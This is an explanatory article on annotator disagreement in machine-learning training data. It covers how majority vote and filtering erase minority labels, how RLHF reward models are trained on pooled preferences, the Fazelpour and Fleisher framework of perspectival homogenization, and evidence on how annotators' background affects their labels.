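# Preserving annotator disagreement in training data: when it is worth keeping, how to collect it and how to record it

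## How labels are collected, and where disagreement is lost

Annotators are people who label examples so that a machine-learning system can learn from their judgments. They mark posts as hateful or harmless, grade answers for helpfulness, or say which of two chatbot replies they prefer. They often disagree about the same item. Most projects reduce their answers to a single label per item before training, which discards any information in the disagreement. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) proposes a framework for deciding when disagreement is worth keeping and how to keep it.

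### What annotators do

In a classification task, the annotator picks a category from a list. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) re-examines a typical case, HateXplain, a public collection of 20,148 posts. Three crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, labeled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. A classifier trained on these labels learns to assign them to new posts.

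Chatbots are trained on a different kind of judgment, in which an annotator sees a prompt with two replies and says which is better, and usually by how much. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with "about the same" in the middle. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes a dataset from the chip maker NVIDIA, used six grades with no midpoint, plus an option for cases where neither reply was valid, and asked for a justification of one or two sentences. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked four to nine replies at a time. A ranking of K replies yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine replies give 36 comparisons.

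These comparisons train a reward model, which is separate from the chatbot and gives each reply a single score. For every pair, training lowers −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the reply the annotator preferred, r_l is the score of the other, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The difference between two replies' scores therefore represents the log odds that a person prefers the first reply to the second. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its replies earn high scores. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

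### From several labels to one

Aggregation is any rule that turns several annotators' labels for an item into one. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) names majority vote for categories and averaging for ratings as the two common rules.

In an invented example, five annotators judge one post, and two say "toxic" while three say "not toxic". Majority vote stores "not toxic", just as it would if all five had agreed. Yet only four of the ten possible pairs of annotators agree, which is the lowest agreement possible among five people on a yes-or-no question. If one of the three had chosen "toxic" instead, the label would have flipped. Such splits are common. Muhumuza and colleagues found that the three annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts in HateXplain.

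Aggregating labels cancels out some of the mistakes people make when they misread or misclick, provided they make them independently. In the experiments behind *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), single annotators agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, while the most common label of three annotators agreed with them 77% of the time. This is a gain in accuracy only if the researchers were right.

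Projects usually report agreement over a whole dataset as one figure. A plain percentage can be misleadingly high when most items have the same label. If nearly every post is harmless, two people who click "not toxic" without reading will agree nearly always. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as much as chance would produce. Cohen's kappa, a related statistic for pairs of annotators, is 1 and 0 in the same cases. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) preferred kappa for an earlier NVIDIA dataset because few of their roughly 1,000 annotators had labelled the same items. Neither statistic shows why people disagreed, because both carelessness and questions on which careful people differ can lower it.

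The habit of merging labels rests on an old model of annotation that treats disagreement as noise. Dawid and Skene formalized it in 1979. In their model, every item has one hidden true label, every annotator has a characteristic pattern of errors, and an algorithm estimates both together, as Xu and Jurgens explain in *Beyond Consensus* (2026). Aroyo and Welty questioned in 2015 whether crowdsourced labels have a single underlying truth, and in 2022 Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that each have a valid reason, as opposed to annotation errors such as a slip or a misread instruction. Work in this spirit is now called perspectivism, but practice has changed less than theory. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) report in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that major public preference datasets have either one annotator per item or one merged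 label, and *Hidden Consensus* (2026) still describes the standard RLHF pipeline as one that fits a reward model to pooled judgments. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) states the assumption this requires, that aggregation recovers "the true signal" when annotators disagree.

### Where the disagreement disappears

In the 3–2 example the loss is easy to see, because five labels exist until the vote. Much disagreement never gets that far.

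**Recruitment.** A post that divides one group of five annotators might get the same label from all five members of another. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork platform, are younger and more often white than the country as a whole. Many projects also set no limit on how much one person may label, so a dataset can end up reflecting its most prolific workers. Screening can narrow the pool further. OpenAI chose its roughly 40 InstructGPT contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. The evidence on whether this made the group more like-minded is mixed. A second group that had not gone through the screening agreed among themselves 77.3% of the time, against 72.6% for the screened group, but both groups came from the same vendors.

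Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured more directly how the choice of annotators affects labels. MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between chatbot replies, has labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts for every pair of replies. On 2,885 pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts, but the two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. With only two people in each group, some reversals would occur even if both groups came from one population. Where opinion in that population is evenly divided, two groups that are each unanimous will choose opposite winners half the time. The 9.2% figure is therefore better evidence that a label depends on which individuals a project hires than that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. Both sets of labels produced the same ranking of six chatbots, since reversals largely cancel in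 an average. Jha does not expect them to cancel in a reward model, which learns from each pair separately, but the study did not train one.

Set-up starts with the choice of answer options. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), from an earlier NVIDIA project, removed the option to call two replies equally good so that annotators had to choose. OpenAI encouraged ties in its interface for InstructGPT. Forcing a choice makes people look harder, but it may also record a preference the annotator doesn't have. Such preferences can be unstable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons three days later and favoured the same reply in 68% of them.

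Some designs rule out disagreement. PRISM, another preference dataset, assigns one participant to each conversation, as Jha points out, so no two people rate the same item. Other designs put pressure on annotators. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers in *The Consensus Trap* and described two such pressures. The first is that annotators increasingly check labels proposed by a model, and people tend to confirm a plausible suggestion. The second is that workers who fear for their pay try to guess what the client wants. Either could turn the 3–2 post into a 5–0 post without changing anyone's mind. The review does not estimate how many labels change this way. Fazelpour and Fleisher add the most common feature, which is that annotators work alone and seldom give reasons.

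Even a careful project can discard many labels after collecting them, as HelpSteer2 did with roughly half of its annotations. At least three people rated each reply, and two more joined when the first three differed widely. The team kept the three ratings closest to one another, the vendor removed annotators who often disagreed with the rest, and a final filter dropped about 10% of the samples.

HelpSteer2-Preference used a similar rule, which can drop a pair whose annotators split 2–1 but keep one with a closer 3–2 split. The rule keeps the three most similar scores, averages them and rounds the result; pairs that round to zero do not enter training. A score of −1 means a slight preference for the first reply, and 1 means a slight preference for the second. If three annotators answer −1, −1 and 1, the average is about −0.33, which rounds to zero, so the pair is dropped. If five annotators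 split 3–2, as in the toxic post, with scores of −1, −1, −1, 1 and 1, the three most similar scores are all −1, and the pair enters the dataset as a unanimous preference.

Filtering raised agreement on the preferences from a kappa of 0.489 to 0.878. A rule that keeps the scores that agree will raise agreement whether or not the discarded scores were mistaken, though Wang and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign of reliability. Their aim was a good reward model, and a model trained on HelpSteer2 did well, reaching 88.8% on RewardBench, a standard test, against 73.9% for the same base model trained on an older dataset. But the datasets differ in more than their filtering, and RewardBench cannot detect the loss of a minority view because each of its items has one correct winner.

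In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual labels for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref with help from the datasets' creators. Leaving aside slight preferences, annotators disagreed about the winner on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs. Whether HelpSteer2 users can see this disagreement depends on the version. Jha found only aggregated scores with no annotator identity, while Xu and colleagues report an update with individual annotations. Anyone who plans to study disagreement in a public dataset should check that it includes both individual labels and anonymous identifiers linking them to annotators.

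### Perspectival homogenization

Fazelpour and Fleisher call the common element in these losses perspectival homogenization: some aspect of how people design, evaluate or align an AI system unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement or diversity of perspectives. The suppression can be deliberate or accidental, and it can either exclude perspectives or weaken their influence. Majority vote excludes the two "toxic" labels from the record. Averaging weakens their influence by storing a toxicity of 0.4. Both labels still count towards that score, but if a platform removes only posts above 0.5, the post stays up, as it would under majority vote.

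Because of the word "relevant" in this definition, discarding the label of someone who hit the wrong button does not count as homogenization. An auditor therefore cannot identify homogenization from the aggregation rule alone and needs some idea of why the minority disagreed, which makes the concept harder to apply than a count of dropped labels.

Perspectival homogenization differs from algorithmic monoculture, in which many companies use similar models and their systems may all fail in the same way. Perspectival homogenization can affect one system even when every other system in the market is different. Several content moderation systems might each ignore the dissenters in their own annotator pool and still make different mistakes, because each pool had a different majority.

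Fazelpour and Fleisher give three reasons to treat the handling of disagreement as a risk of the procedure, in addition to testing the finished product for accuracy and fairness. First, knowing where a fault arose helps people repair it. A fairness constraint added during training may do nothing about a skewed sample of people, and can even hurt the groups it should protect. Second, a team can answer only for what it controls. Label collection and model training often fall to separate teams, sometimes in separate organisations, and the team collecting labels can answer for its own handling of disagreement but not for a model it never sees. For HelpSteer2, the vendor Scale AI supplied and vetted the annotators, and NVIDIA trained the models. Third, Fazelpour and Fleisher hold that stating one's assumptions and exposing them to criticism is valuable in itself, however the product turns out.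 Someone who cares only about results can reject this third reason and keep the other two.

### The three stages

The framework groups the decisions into three stages, which correspond fairly closely to the points where disagreement is lost. It also covers tasks other than labelling, such as red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

| Stage | Questions in Fazelpour and Fleisher | In the 3–2 example |
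|---|---|---|
| Antecedent | Can disagreement bring knowledge on this task, and under what conditions? Whose perspectives should the project select? | Whether dissent about toxicity can teach anything, and who the five people are |
| Process | How should the project structure the task and the communication? How should it handle costs such as friction and lost time? | Whether the five work alone, see each other's labels or give reasons |
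| Outcomes | How should the project document disagreement? What can people learn from it, and how can communication help them learn? | Whether the file holds "not toxic", "3–2" or five separate labels |

Fazelpour and Fleisher defend disagreement on epistemic grounds, meaning its benefits for knowledge, such as wider evidence and better-calibrated confidence. They argue that AI research has paid too little attention to these benefits, so they set political reasons aside without rejecting them. A dataset builder therefore cannot use their framework to settle whether people affected by a moderation system have a right to a say in it, since such a right would not depend on whether their labels improve anyone's knowledge. Xu and colleagues instead treat preserving human label variation as an end in itself.

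Fazelpour and Fleisher say that not all minority positions merit preservation on epistemic grounds. Suppose two of five annotators call a post toxic. They may have recognised a coded slur that the other three didn't know, or they may have missed an obvious joke. A reader can't tell which happened from the stored label "not toxic", or from a bare record of the 3–2 split.

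## Deciding whether disagreement on a task can teach anything

A project cannot know in advance why two of its five annotators will call a post toxic. It can examine the task, though, and ask whether careful people would have anything to learn from one another's answers. This decision opens the antecedent stage. It comes before recruitment because it affects how many people a project needs and what instructions to give them. Fazelpour and Fleisher describe the kinds of task on which disagreement helps but do not give a checklist. Their account, combined with research on annotation, suggests these questions:

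1. Will the system apply a rule that somebody has already set, or does the project want to find out what people believe or what is true? If there is a rule, write it out in detail and treat disagreement as a fault to fix, either in the rule or in how people apply it.
2. Does each item include the information a careful person needs? If not, supply it first, because people will otherwise fill the gap with different guesses.
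3. Does a good answer take knowledge or skill that some competent people have and others lack? If any attentive person can answer, extra annotators mainly catch slips.
4. Would the available people make different mistakes? If they would all make the same ones, hiring more of them adds little.
5. Would anyone act differently on learning that an item had split? If the competing answers are interchangeable, one is enough.

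The project has reason to pay for several annotators per item and to keep their labels separate if the annotators know different things, they make different mistakes, and their disagreement would matter to someone.

### Applying a rule or recording beliefs

The first thing to decide is what the labels are for, because that determines what a 3–2 split between annotators means. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two approaches in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive labelling, annotators apply the single belief written into the guidelines, whatever their own views. In descriptive labelling, they give their own beliefs, much as they would in a survey.

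To compare descriptive and prescriptive annotation, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech and had detailed guidelines to consult. The control group got the prescriptive question and a short definition but no guidelines. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.20 in the descriptive group, 0.78 in the prescriptive group and 0.15 in the control group.

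Annotators in the control group agreed with each other no more than those who gave personal opinions, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided each group. A team that writes a one-paragraph definition may therefore collect opinions while believing it is enforcing a rule. Röttger and colleagues criticize this because the resulting dataset neither surveys people's beliefs properly nor applies one belief consistently.

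A team should enforce a single rule when someone with authority has set it and the system's job is to apply it evenly. Social media companies moderate posts under such policies, and the Facebook moderator guidelines that a whistleblower shared in 2021 ran to 300 pages. An annotator who finds the policy too lenient should still follow it, because labels based on personal opinion would make the classifier less consistent without changing the policy. Disagreement is still useful to the team as a sign that annotators have misread the guidelines or that the guidelines do not cover a case.

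Written rules also let outsiders see which belief a system applies, and contest it. But someone has to choose that belief, and if the people a policy affects have no part in writing it, their perspectives are missing before labelling starts and changing the voting rule can't restore them.

High agreement doesn't show that a rule is good, either. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) retell how UCLA researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were. They focused on getting annotators to agree, and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have accepted.

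The wording of the question matters too. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues in which some annotators said whether an outfit matched a description, and others said whether it broke a dress code based on the same description. People were less willing to report a violation than to report the features that constituted one. A team training a system to enforce a rule should ask annotators about violations directly, because a system trained on violations inferred from factual labels will be stricter than the people who labelled the data.

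### Why different views can help

When no rule settles the answer in advance, Fazelpour and Fleisher expect diverse views to be most useful on tasks that are complex or uncertain, or that need situated knowledge, which people gain from their own circumstances. Their example of a complex task is labelling conversations between patients and a healthcare chatbot, which takes medical background, attention to the facts of the case and sound inference. Few annotators are equally strong in all three. Recognising a coded slur takes situated knowledge, since people who have been its targets are more likely to know it. Fazelpour and Fleisher expect differences in background to matter much less on routine tasks that need little skill.

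The benefit comes from less correlated errors. People who know different things and reason in different ways tend to go wrong on different items, so when one person is wrong, others are more likely to be right. Suppose five annotators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right on 94% of items. If they all go wrong on the same items, the majority is right on 80%, which is no better than a single annotator. Fazelpour and Fleisher also describe benefits that arise only when people discuss their answers, so annotators who work alone miss them.

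A much-cited result appears to go further. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, simulated a search for the highest of 2,000 random values between 0 and 100, arranged in a circle. Each problem solver had three step lengths, such as 1, 4 and 11, and moved ahead by one of them whenever that led to a higher value. When one solver got stuck, the next took over from the same point, and the group stopped when no member could reach a higher value.

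Hong and Page compared the ten solvers who did best alone with ten drawn at random. Averaged over 50 trials, the best solvers reached a value of 92.56 and the random ones 94.53. With a wider choice of step lengths, the scores were 93.52 and 96.08. Hong and Page argued that the top performers did worse because they resembled one another and so got stuck in the same places. They summed up the finding as "diversity trumps ability" and added a theorem giving conditions under which it must hold.

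The mathematician Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the theorem is trivial once a missing assumption is added. The theorem assumes that no solver always finds the best answer, but that for every inferior answer some solver can improve on it. A group that includes every type of solver must then succeed. The group of "best" solvers fails because the theorem allows unlimited copies of each type, so a large enough draw fills this group with copies of the single best solver. No employer or annotation project chooses between groups like these. In Thompson's illustration, each throw of a die picks one of six types of solver. Fifty throws will probably include all six types, while the best fifty from 10,000 throws will almost certainly be copies of the same solver.

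Thompson also reran the simulation and found that groups chosen to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median random group, which suggests that the benefit came from randomness. This result is strong evidence against Hong and Page's measure of diversity, but it less clearly undermines their explanation. The measure compares lists of steps position by position, so it treats the lists 5, 6, 9 and 9, 5, 6 as completely different. Both contain the same steps, so solvers who use them get stuck at the same points. Another weakness of the simulation is that the solvers hardly differed in ability. In one run that Hong and Page report, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so choosing at random reduced the group's skill very little.

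Later critics reached similar conclusions. In *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, Romaniega (2023) spells out the theorem's assumptions, including that everyone values answers identically and that nobody ever makes an answer worse. Under assumptions that Romaniega considers more realistic, a theorem of the same form favours ability, although Romaniega still counts diversity as one important factor. In *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, Reijula and Kuorikoski (2022) replicated the models and concluded that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence of when it does.

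Even if Hong and Page's theorem were beyond criticism, it would not support hiring a varied group of annotators and then taking a majority vote. Their model assumes that when one solver sees an improvement, the whole group moves to it, whereas in a majority vote of five, an annotator who alone sees what the others missed is outvoted four to one.

The case for less correlated errors follows from ordinary probability and does not need the theorem. How much ability to give up for variety depends on the task. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research which found that diversity matters more when people estimate a quantity, while individual ability matters more on hard technical or mathematical problems. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* lists conditions that favour random groups over expert ones, including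 a problem with many places to get stuck and a large number of possible methods. A project that rates how harmful posts are has better grounds for seeking variety than one that checks mathematical proofs, which should first look for people who can follow the proof.

### Tasks with a right answer

Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that disagreement can be worth studying even when a question has a correct answer, because most annotators may have missed it. Many researchers assume that disagreement is worth studying only on subjective tasks, since they expect averaging to remove mistakes when there is a correct answer. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of an evaluator who spots a privacy risk in a chatbot's output because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with it. Whether the attack would work is a matter of fact, but a vote among evaluators who don't know about those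 datasets would give the wrong answer.

Kraus and Kroll sort tasks on a scale from the observable to the personal. Counting how often the name "Susan" occurs in a document is at the observable end, and someone who gives a different number has probably miscounted. Tasks such as image classification are in the middle, because guidelines can define them well but still leave room for reasonable disagreement. At the personal end, annotators have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, for example to identify sexist language. The scale works for the name count partly because the count has a right answer, and partly because anyone who pays attention can find it. The privacy risk is just as factual, but most people would miss it.

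The best evidence that experts disagree on such questions comes from medicine. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 pathologists from eight US states to each diagnose 60 breast biopsy slides from a set of 240. The pathologists worked independently and produced 6,900 diagnoses. Three internationally recognised specialists had already diagnosed all 240 cases separately. They agreed unanimously on only 75% of them, then met to settle the rest.

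The pathologists' diagnoses matched the specialists' final ones 75.3% of the time. The rate was 96% for invasive cancer, 87% for benign tissue, 84% for ductal carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts) and 48% for atypia, a milder abnormality that raises the risk of cancer. The researchers deliberately included many cases of atypia and carcinoma in situ, so the overall figure probably understates agreement in everyday practice.

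In one case, two of the three specialists at first missed a tiny area of invasive cancer, which the panel confirmed when it met. A majority vote on their initial diagnoses would have recorded the less serious one and discarded the correct one. This is a single slide, but it shows the kind of loss that Fazelpour and Fleisher have in mind, on a factual question.

The low figure for atypia is harder to interpret. Elmore and colleagues point out that the diagnostic categories divide a continuous range of tissue from benign to malignant. They gave the pathologists no standard definitions, so some of the disagreement may be about where to draw the lines between categories. They also had no evidence that the specialists' diagnoses predicted patients' outcomes better than the other pathologists' did. The 75.3% therefore measures agreement with a respected panel, which may differ from accuracy.

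Much disagreement between experts has little practical importance. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two experts answered 500 questions about the records of patients with myeloma, a blood cancer. They agreed directly on 65.2%. Of the 143 disputed items that an adjudicator resolved, 39.2% involved equivalent answers and another 36.4% involved differences of no clinical importance. Only 8.4%, about 12 items, were clinically significant disagreements. The raw agreement rate alone would have greatly overstated how much the experts disagreed on matters of clinical importance, but someone still had to read all the disputed items to find those 12.

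Experts may also disagree because a question leaves something out. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' replies to health questions met set criteria. These graders disagreed on 22.5% of cases. For 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had noted what kind of uncertainty the question involved. The graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, but on 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty.

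This result complicates the advice to look for uncertainty. Physicians' labels will match when they agree that a question is open and that a good reply should admit it, as they may. An underspecified question produces disagreement that better wording could have prevented. Both effects are modest, since the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most of it remains unexplained. The data also can't show whether a dissenter was alone or one of many, because 94% of the cases had exactly two graders.

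### How much a split should lower confidence

Disagreement can be informative even when nobody learns who was right, because it helps indicate how far to trust the label. Philosophers call this higher-order evidence. For example, the words of a post are evidence about whether it is toxic, but when annotators disagree about the post, their disagreement is also evidence about how reliable any one verdict is.

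The vote split can greatly affect how confident we should be in the majority answer. Suppose a post is as likely to be toxic as not, and five annotators judge it independently, each with an 80% chance of being right whichever answer is correct. By Bayes' rule, each vote for an answer multiplies its odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each vote against it divides them by 4. After a 3–2 vote, the odds that the majority is right are 4³/4², or 4 to 1. After a 5–0 vote, they are 4⁵, or 1,024 to 1.

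| Vote | Odds that the majority is right | Probability | Share of all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1,024 to 1 | 99.9% | 32.8% |
| 4–1 | 64 to 1 | 98.5% | 41.6% |
| 3–2 | 4 to 1 | 80.0% | 25.6% |

A 3–2 vote is no more reliable than one annotator's label, because the other four votes cancel out. Yet majority voting stores the same label in all three rows. On these assumptions, about 6% of the stored labels are wrong, and 88% of the wrong ones come from 3–2 votes. A team that kept the vote counts could cover nearly nine-tenths of its errors by rechecking only the quarter of items with 3–2 votes, instead of having to recheck everything.

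All of this assumes that the annotators make their errors independently. If none of the five has heard of a coded slur, they will all pass the post for the same reason, and their unanimous vote is no stronger evidence than one annotator's. When errors coincide completely, a 5–0 vote is right 80% of the time, not the 99.9% given in the table. Partial overlap also makes a unanimous vote much less reliable. Suppose that on one item in ten all five annotators give the same answer for the same reason, with an 80% chance of being right, and that they judge independently on the rest. A unanimous vote is then wrong about 5% of the time, instead of 0.1%.

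Agreement is an unreliable measure of quality. As annotators become more alike, they vote unanimously more often and Krippendorff's alpha rises, but each unanimous vote deserves less trust. Fazelpour and Fleisher similarly argue that people support a conclusion more strongly when they reach it for different reasons than when they all reason the same way.

Annotators also differ in reliability. Suppose that the two who voted "toxic" recognise the slur and are right 95% of the time on posts like this one, while the other three are right 55% of the time. The two votes give odds of 19² to 1 in favour of "toxic", and the three opposing votes reduce those odds by a factor of about 1.8, to nearly 200 to 1. The minority is almost certainly right, but a record of only the 3–2 split would favour the wrong label.

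### Is the reasoning circular?

That last calculation relies on knowing who is reliable, which seems to require a set of correct answers. The same objection applies to the whole framework. Fazelpour and Fleisher want to preserve relevant disagreement, meaning the kind that contributes to better results. But to tell whether the two "toxic" labels are relevant, a team would apparently have to know already whether the post is toxic, in which case it wouldn't need annotators.

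The objection is weaker than it looks, because the earlier decision is about types of task and types of knowledge. A team can know that coded slurs exist, and that some people are more likely to recognise them, without knowing whether a particular post contains one. Similarly, the study of biopsies gives a hospital reason to seek second opinions on atypia, though it doesn't identify which diagnoses are wrong.

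Before committing to a design, teams can also run a small pilot and examine the disagreements, as Kraus and Kroll recommend. For each disagreement, the team asks whether it comes from a mistake, ambiguous instructions or the annotators' own judgment, and whether clearer instructions would remove it. Fleisig and colleagues point to control items on which no reasonable person would disagree, which can expose careless annotators without relying on the disputed items.

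*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) tested a way to check annotators without correct answers to compare them against. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow rated how ill patients were, from A for stable to E for severely unstable, in the same 60 snapshots of patient data. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's ratings and measured how well it could reproduce them. A poor score suggests that the consultant rated inconsistently or used a rule too complex for the model to learn.

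The researchers then compared two ways of combining the ratings, using 2,600 outside records of patients who had left intensive care alive or died there within the hour. A model trained on the majority vote of all 11 consultants scored 0.254 on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. A model trained on the vote of only the most reproducible consultants scored 0.438. These consultants still differed from one another, so the check had not simply selected people who agreed. One gave the middle rating to 3.3% of the snapshots and another to 36.7%.

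The evidence is thin, as Sylolypavan and colleagues acknowledge, with only 60 training cases and poor scores for most of the models. The scoring also counted only the extreme ratings, A and E, as correct, which may have lowered the score for the vote of all 11 consultants because it landed in the middle. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and more lenient cut-offs, selecting consultants had only a slight advantage. The study shows that a team can learn something about its annotators without an answer key, but it doesn't show that the consistent ones are right, since someone can apply a mistaken rule consistently.

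The objection still applies when a team doesn't know what it is missing. If nobody on the team has heard of the slur, they may class the task as routine, choose control items without the slur and blame the two dissenting votes on carelessness. People from outside the team are therefore especially useful in a pilot, both to annotate and to review the disagreements. Until they have reviewed them, the team should keep each annotator's pilot labels separate, which costs little because the project has already paid for them.

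## Choosing the annotators

A project that expects to learn from disagreement needs annotators who know different things. Many projects recruit by demographic group, for example by making sure women and members of ethnic minorities help label abusive posts. Fazelpour and Fleisher share the aim but argue that someone can belong to a group without having the knowledge the project needs.

### Standpoints and group membership

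Their argument draws on standpoint theory, a branch of feminist philosophy that studies how social position affects what people know. The theory's supporters share three claims.

The situated knowledge thesis holds that what people are in a position to know depends on their history and social situation. These affect which facts people come across, and also which concepts and habits of attention they develop to suit their lives. Someone who lacks a concept may not notice an example of it even when looking straight at it.

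According to the achievement thesis, people gain a standpoint, which is a set of such concepts and skills, by working together to understand and resist the oppression a group faces. A member of the group may never acquire one, and an outsider can do so only by taking part in that work with the group's members.

A further claim, the epistemic advantage thesis, is that people with a standpoint often know more about certain subjects than people without it. Fazelpour and Fleisher give the example of a Black woman in the United States who recognises "Strong Black Woman" as a harmful stereotype, though it sounds like a compliment. The advantage is limited to such subjects, so it is unlikely to help her with a task like labelling tumours.

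If these claims are right, annotators recruited only for their group membership may lack the relevant knowledge, and the team may still believe it has covered their perspective because it has met its quota. Fazelpour and Fleisher warn of this false confidence. It can spread to later users of the data, who may stop looking for the gap if the documentation lists the group as represented.

Someone who doubts standpoint theory can still accept most of the practical advice. Feminist empiricists explain much the same pattern by differences in evidence, because people who have been the targets of a slur have seen it used more often. The philosopher Liam Kofi Bright argues that any empiricist should accept many of standpoint theory's commitments, given the evidence about the actual world. The two views suggest different remedies, though. A good glossary of coded slurs might close the gap if ordinary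 annotators lack only evidence, but it would help less if they also need practised judgment. A team could test this by giving the glossary to half of its ordinary annotators and checking whether their labels move closer to those of people with experience of the slurs.

### Experience and training

In 2016 Zeerak Waseem compared hate speech labels from feminist and antiracist activists with labels from amateurs recruited without any selection criteria. According to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), the amateurs were more likely to mislabel content as racist or sexist, so the activists applied those labels less readily. But calling the amateurs' labels mistakes treats the activists' labels as the standard, and the comparison alone shows only that the two groups differed. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) reports that including the activists' perspectives also produced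 better-aligned models, but how to interpret that gain depends on whose labels are used to test the models.

Waseem also treated feminist and antiracist activists as one group, which hides any differences between them. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* describes a classifier, trained on expert labels, that flagged tweets as sexist nearly twice as often when they were in language associated with Black Americans as when they were in language associated with white Americans. One possible explanation is that people who know a lot about sexism can still misread a dialect.

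A study by Patton and colleagues separates experience from training more clearly. Annotators looked for signs of coming violence in Twitter images posted by gang-involved young people in Chicago. Díaz and colleagues recount that annotators who lived in Chicago and had ties to the community gave significantly different labels from social work graduate students who had trained for the task. The training evidently did not teach the students what the local annotators knew from experience.

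Annotators' knowledge of a subject can also lead them to misread a text. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts were more likely than lay people to say that a text stated a medical relationship when it didn't, because the experts already knew the relationship to be true.

### How much annotators' traits explain

Recent studies find that demographic groups differ only slightly, on average, in how they label. If the differences were large, recruiting by group would work fairly well despite these objections.

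In *PLURIHARMS*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of 150 mostly borderline requests to a chatbot on a scale from 0 to 100. Features of the request, such as whether it involved child harm or self-harm, explained 27.3% of the variance in ratings. The annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model also included combinations of traits, such as education together with concern for others.

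These figures understate how much traits matter to disagreement. Everyone rated the same requests, so the features of a request cannot by themselves explain why two people rated it differently. If half of the total variance lies between ratings of the same request, traits would explain about 5% of that half, or 14% with the combinations, which is still a small share.

Even the small share may be partly due to chance. The model of traits had a separate baseline for each request but not for each annotator, so one habitually severe person counts as 150 pieces of evidence about people of the same sex and education, although the study compares only 100 people. The most useful result for recruitment is that experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media were the strongest predictors of high ratings, while race and sexual orientation did not predict ratings on their own.

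In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of hateful, toxic or offensive posts, giving every annotator and every post a separate baseline. In the two datasets they analysed whole, with 262 and 1,385 annotators, no trait predicted ratings on its own. They divided the 4,309 annotators of the third dataset into two similar halves, and only one trait, how strongly people felt about protecting others from harm, predicted ratings in both. In the fourth, the consistent predictors were whether annotators wanted the post removed and whether they were fine with seeing it, but asking those questions is nearly the same as asking for the rating.

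Combinations of annotator characteristics and text content mattered more. In one dataset, hateful words affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. Another gave some evidence that women rate posts containing slurs about prostitution as more toxic than men do. Maurer and colleagues used a method that shrinks small and uncertain effects towards zero, so they may have missed some real ones. But only about half of the effects they found in the third dataset appeared in both halves of its annotator pool, which is a reason not to base a recruitment quota on one earlier dataset.

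Other work also finds that annotators' characteristics are only weakly related to their labels on average. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias*, Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2025) attribute at most 8% of the variance in labels of sexism in tweets to demographics, and that figure includes unexplained error. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found an association of 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1, between annotators' ideology and their hate speech labels for posts about US elections. Annotators further to the right used the label more. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, so which annotators are stricter evidently depends on the posts.

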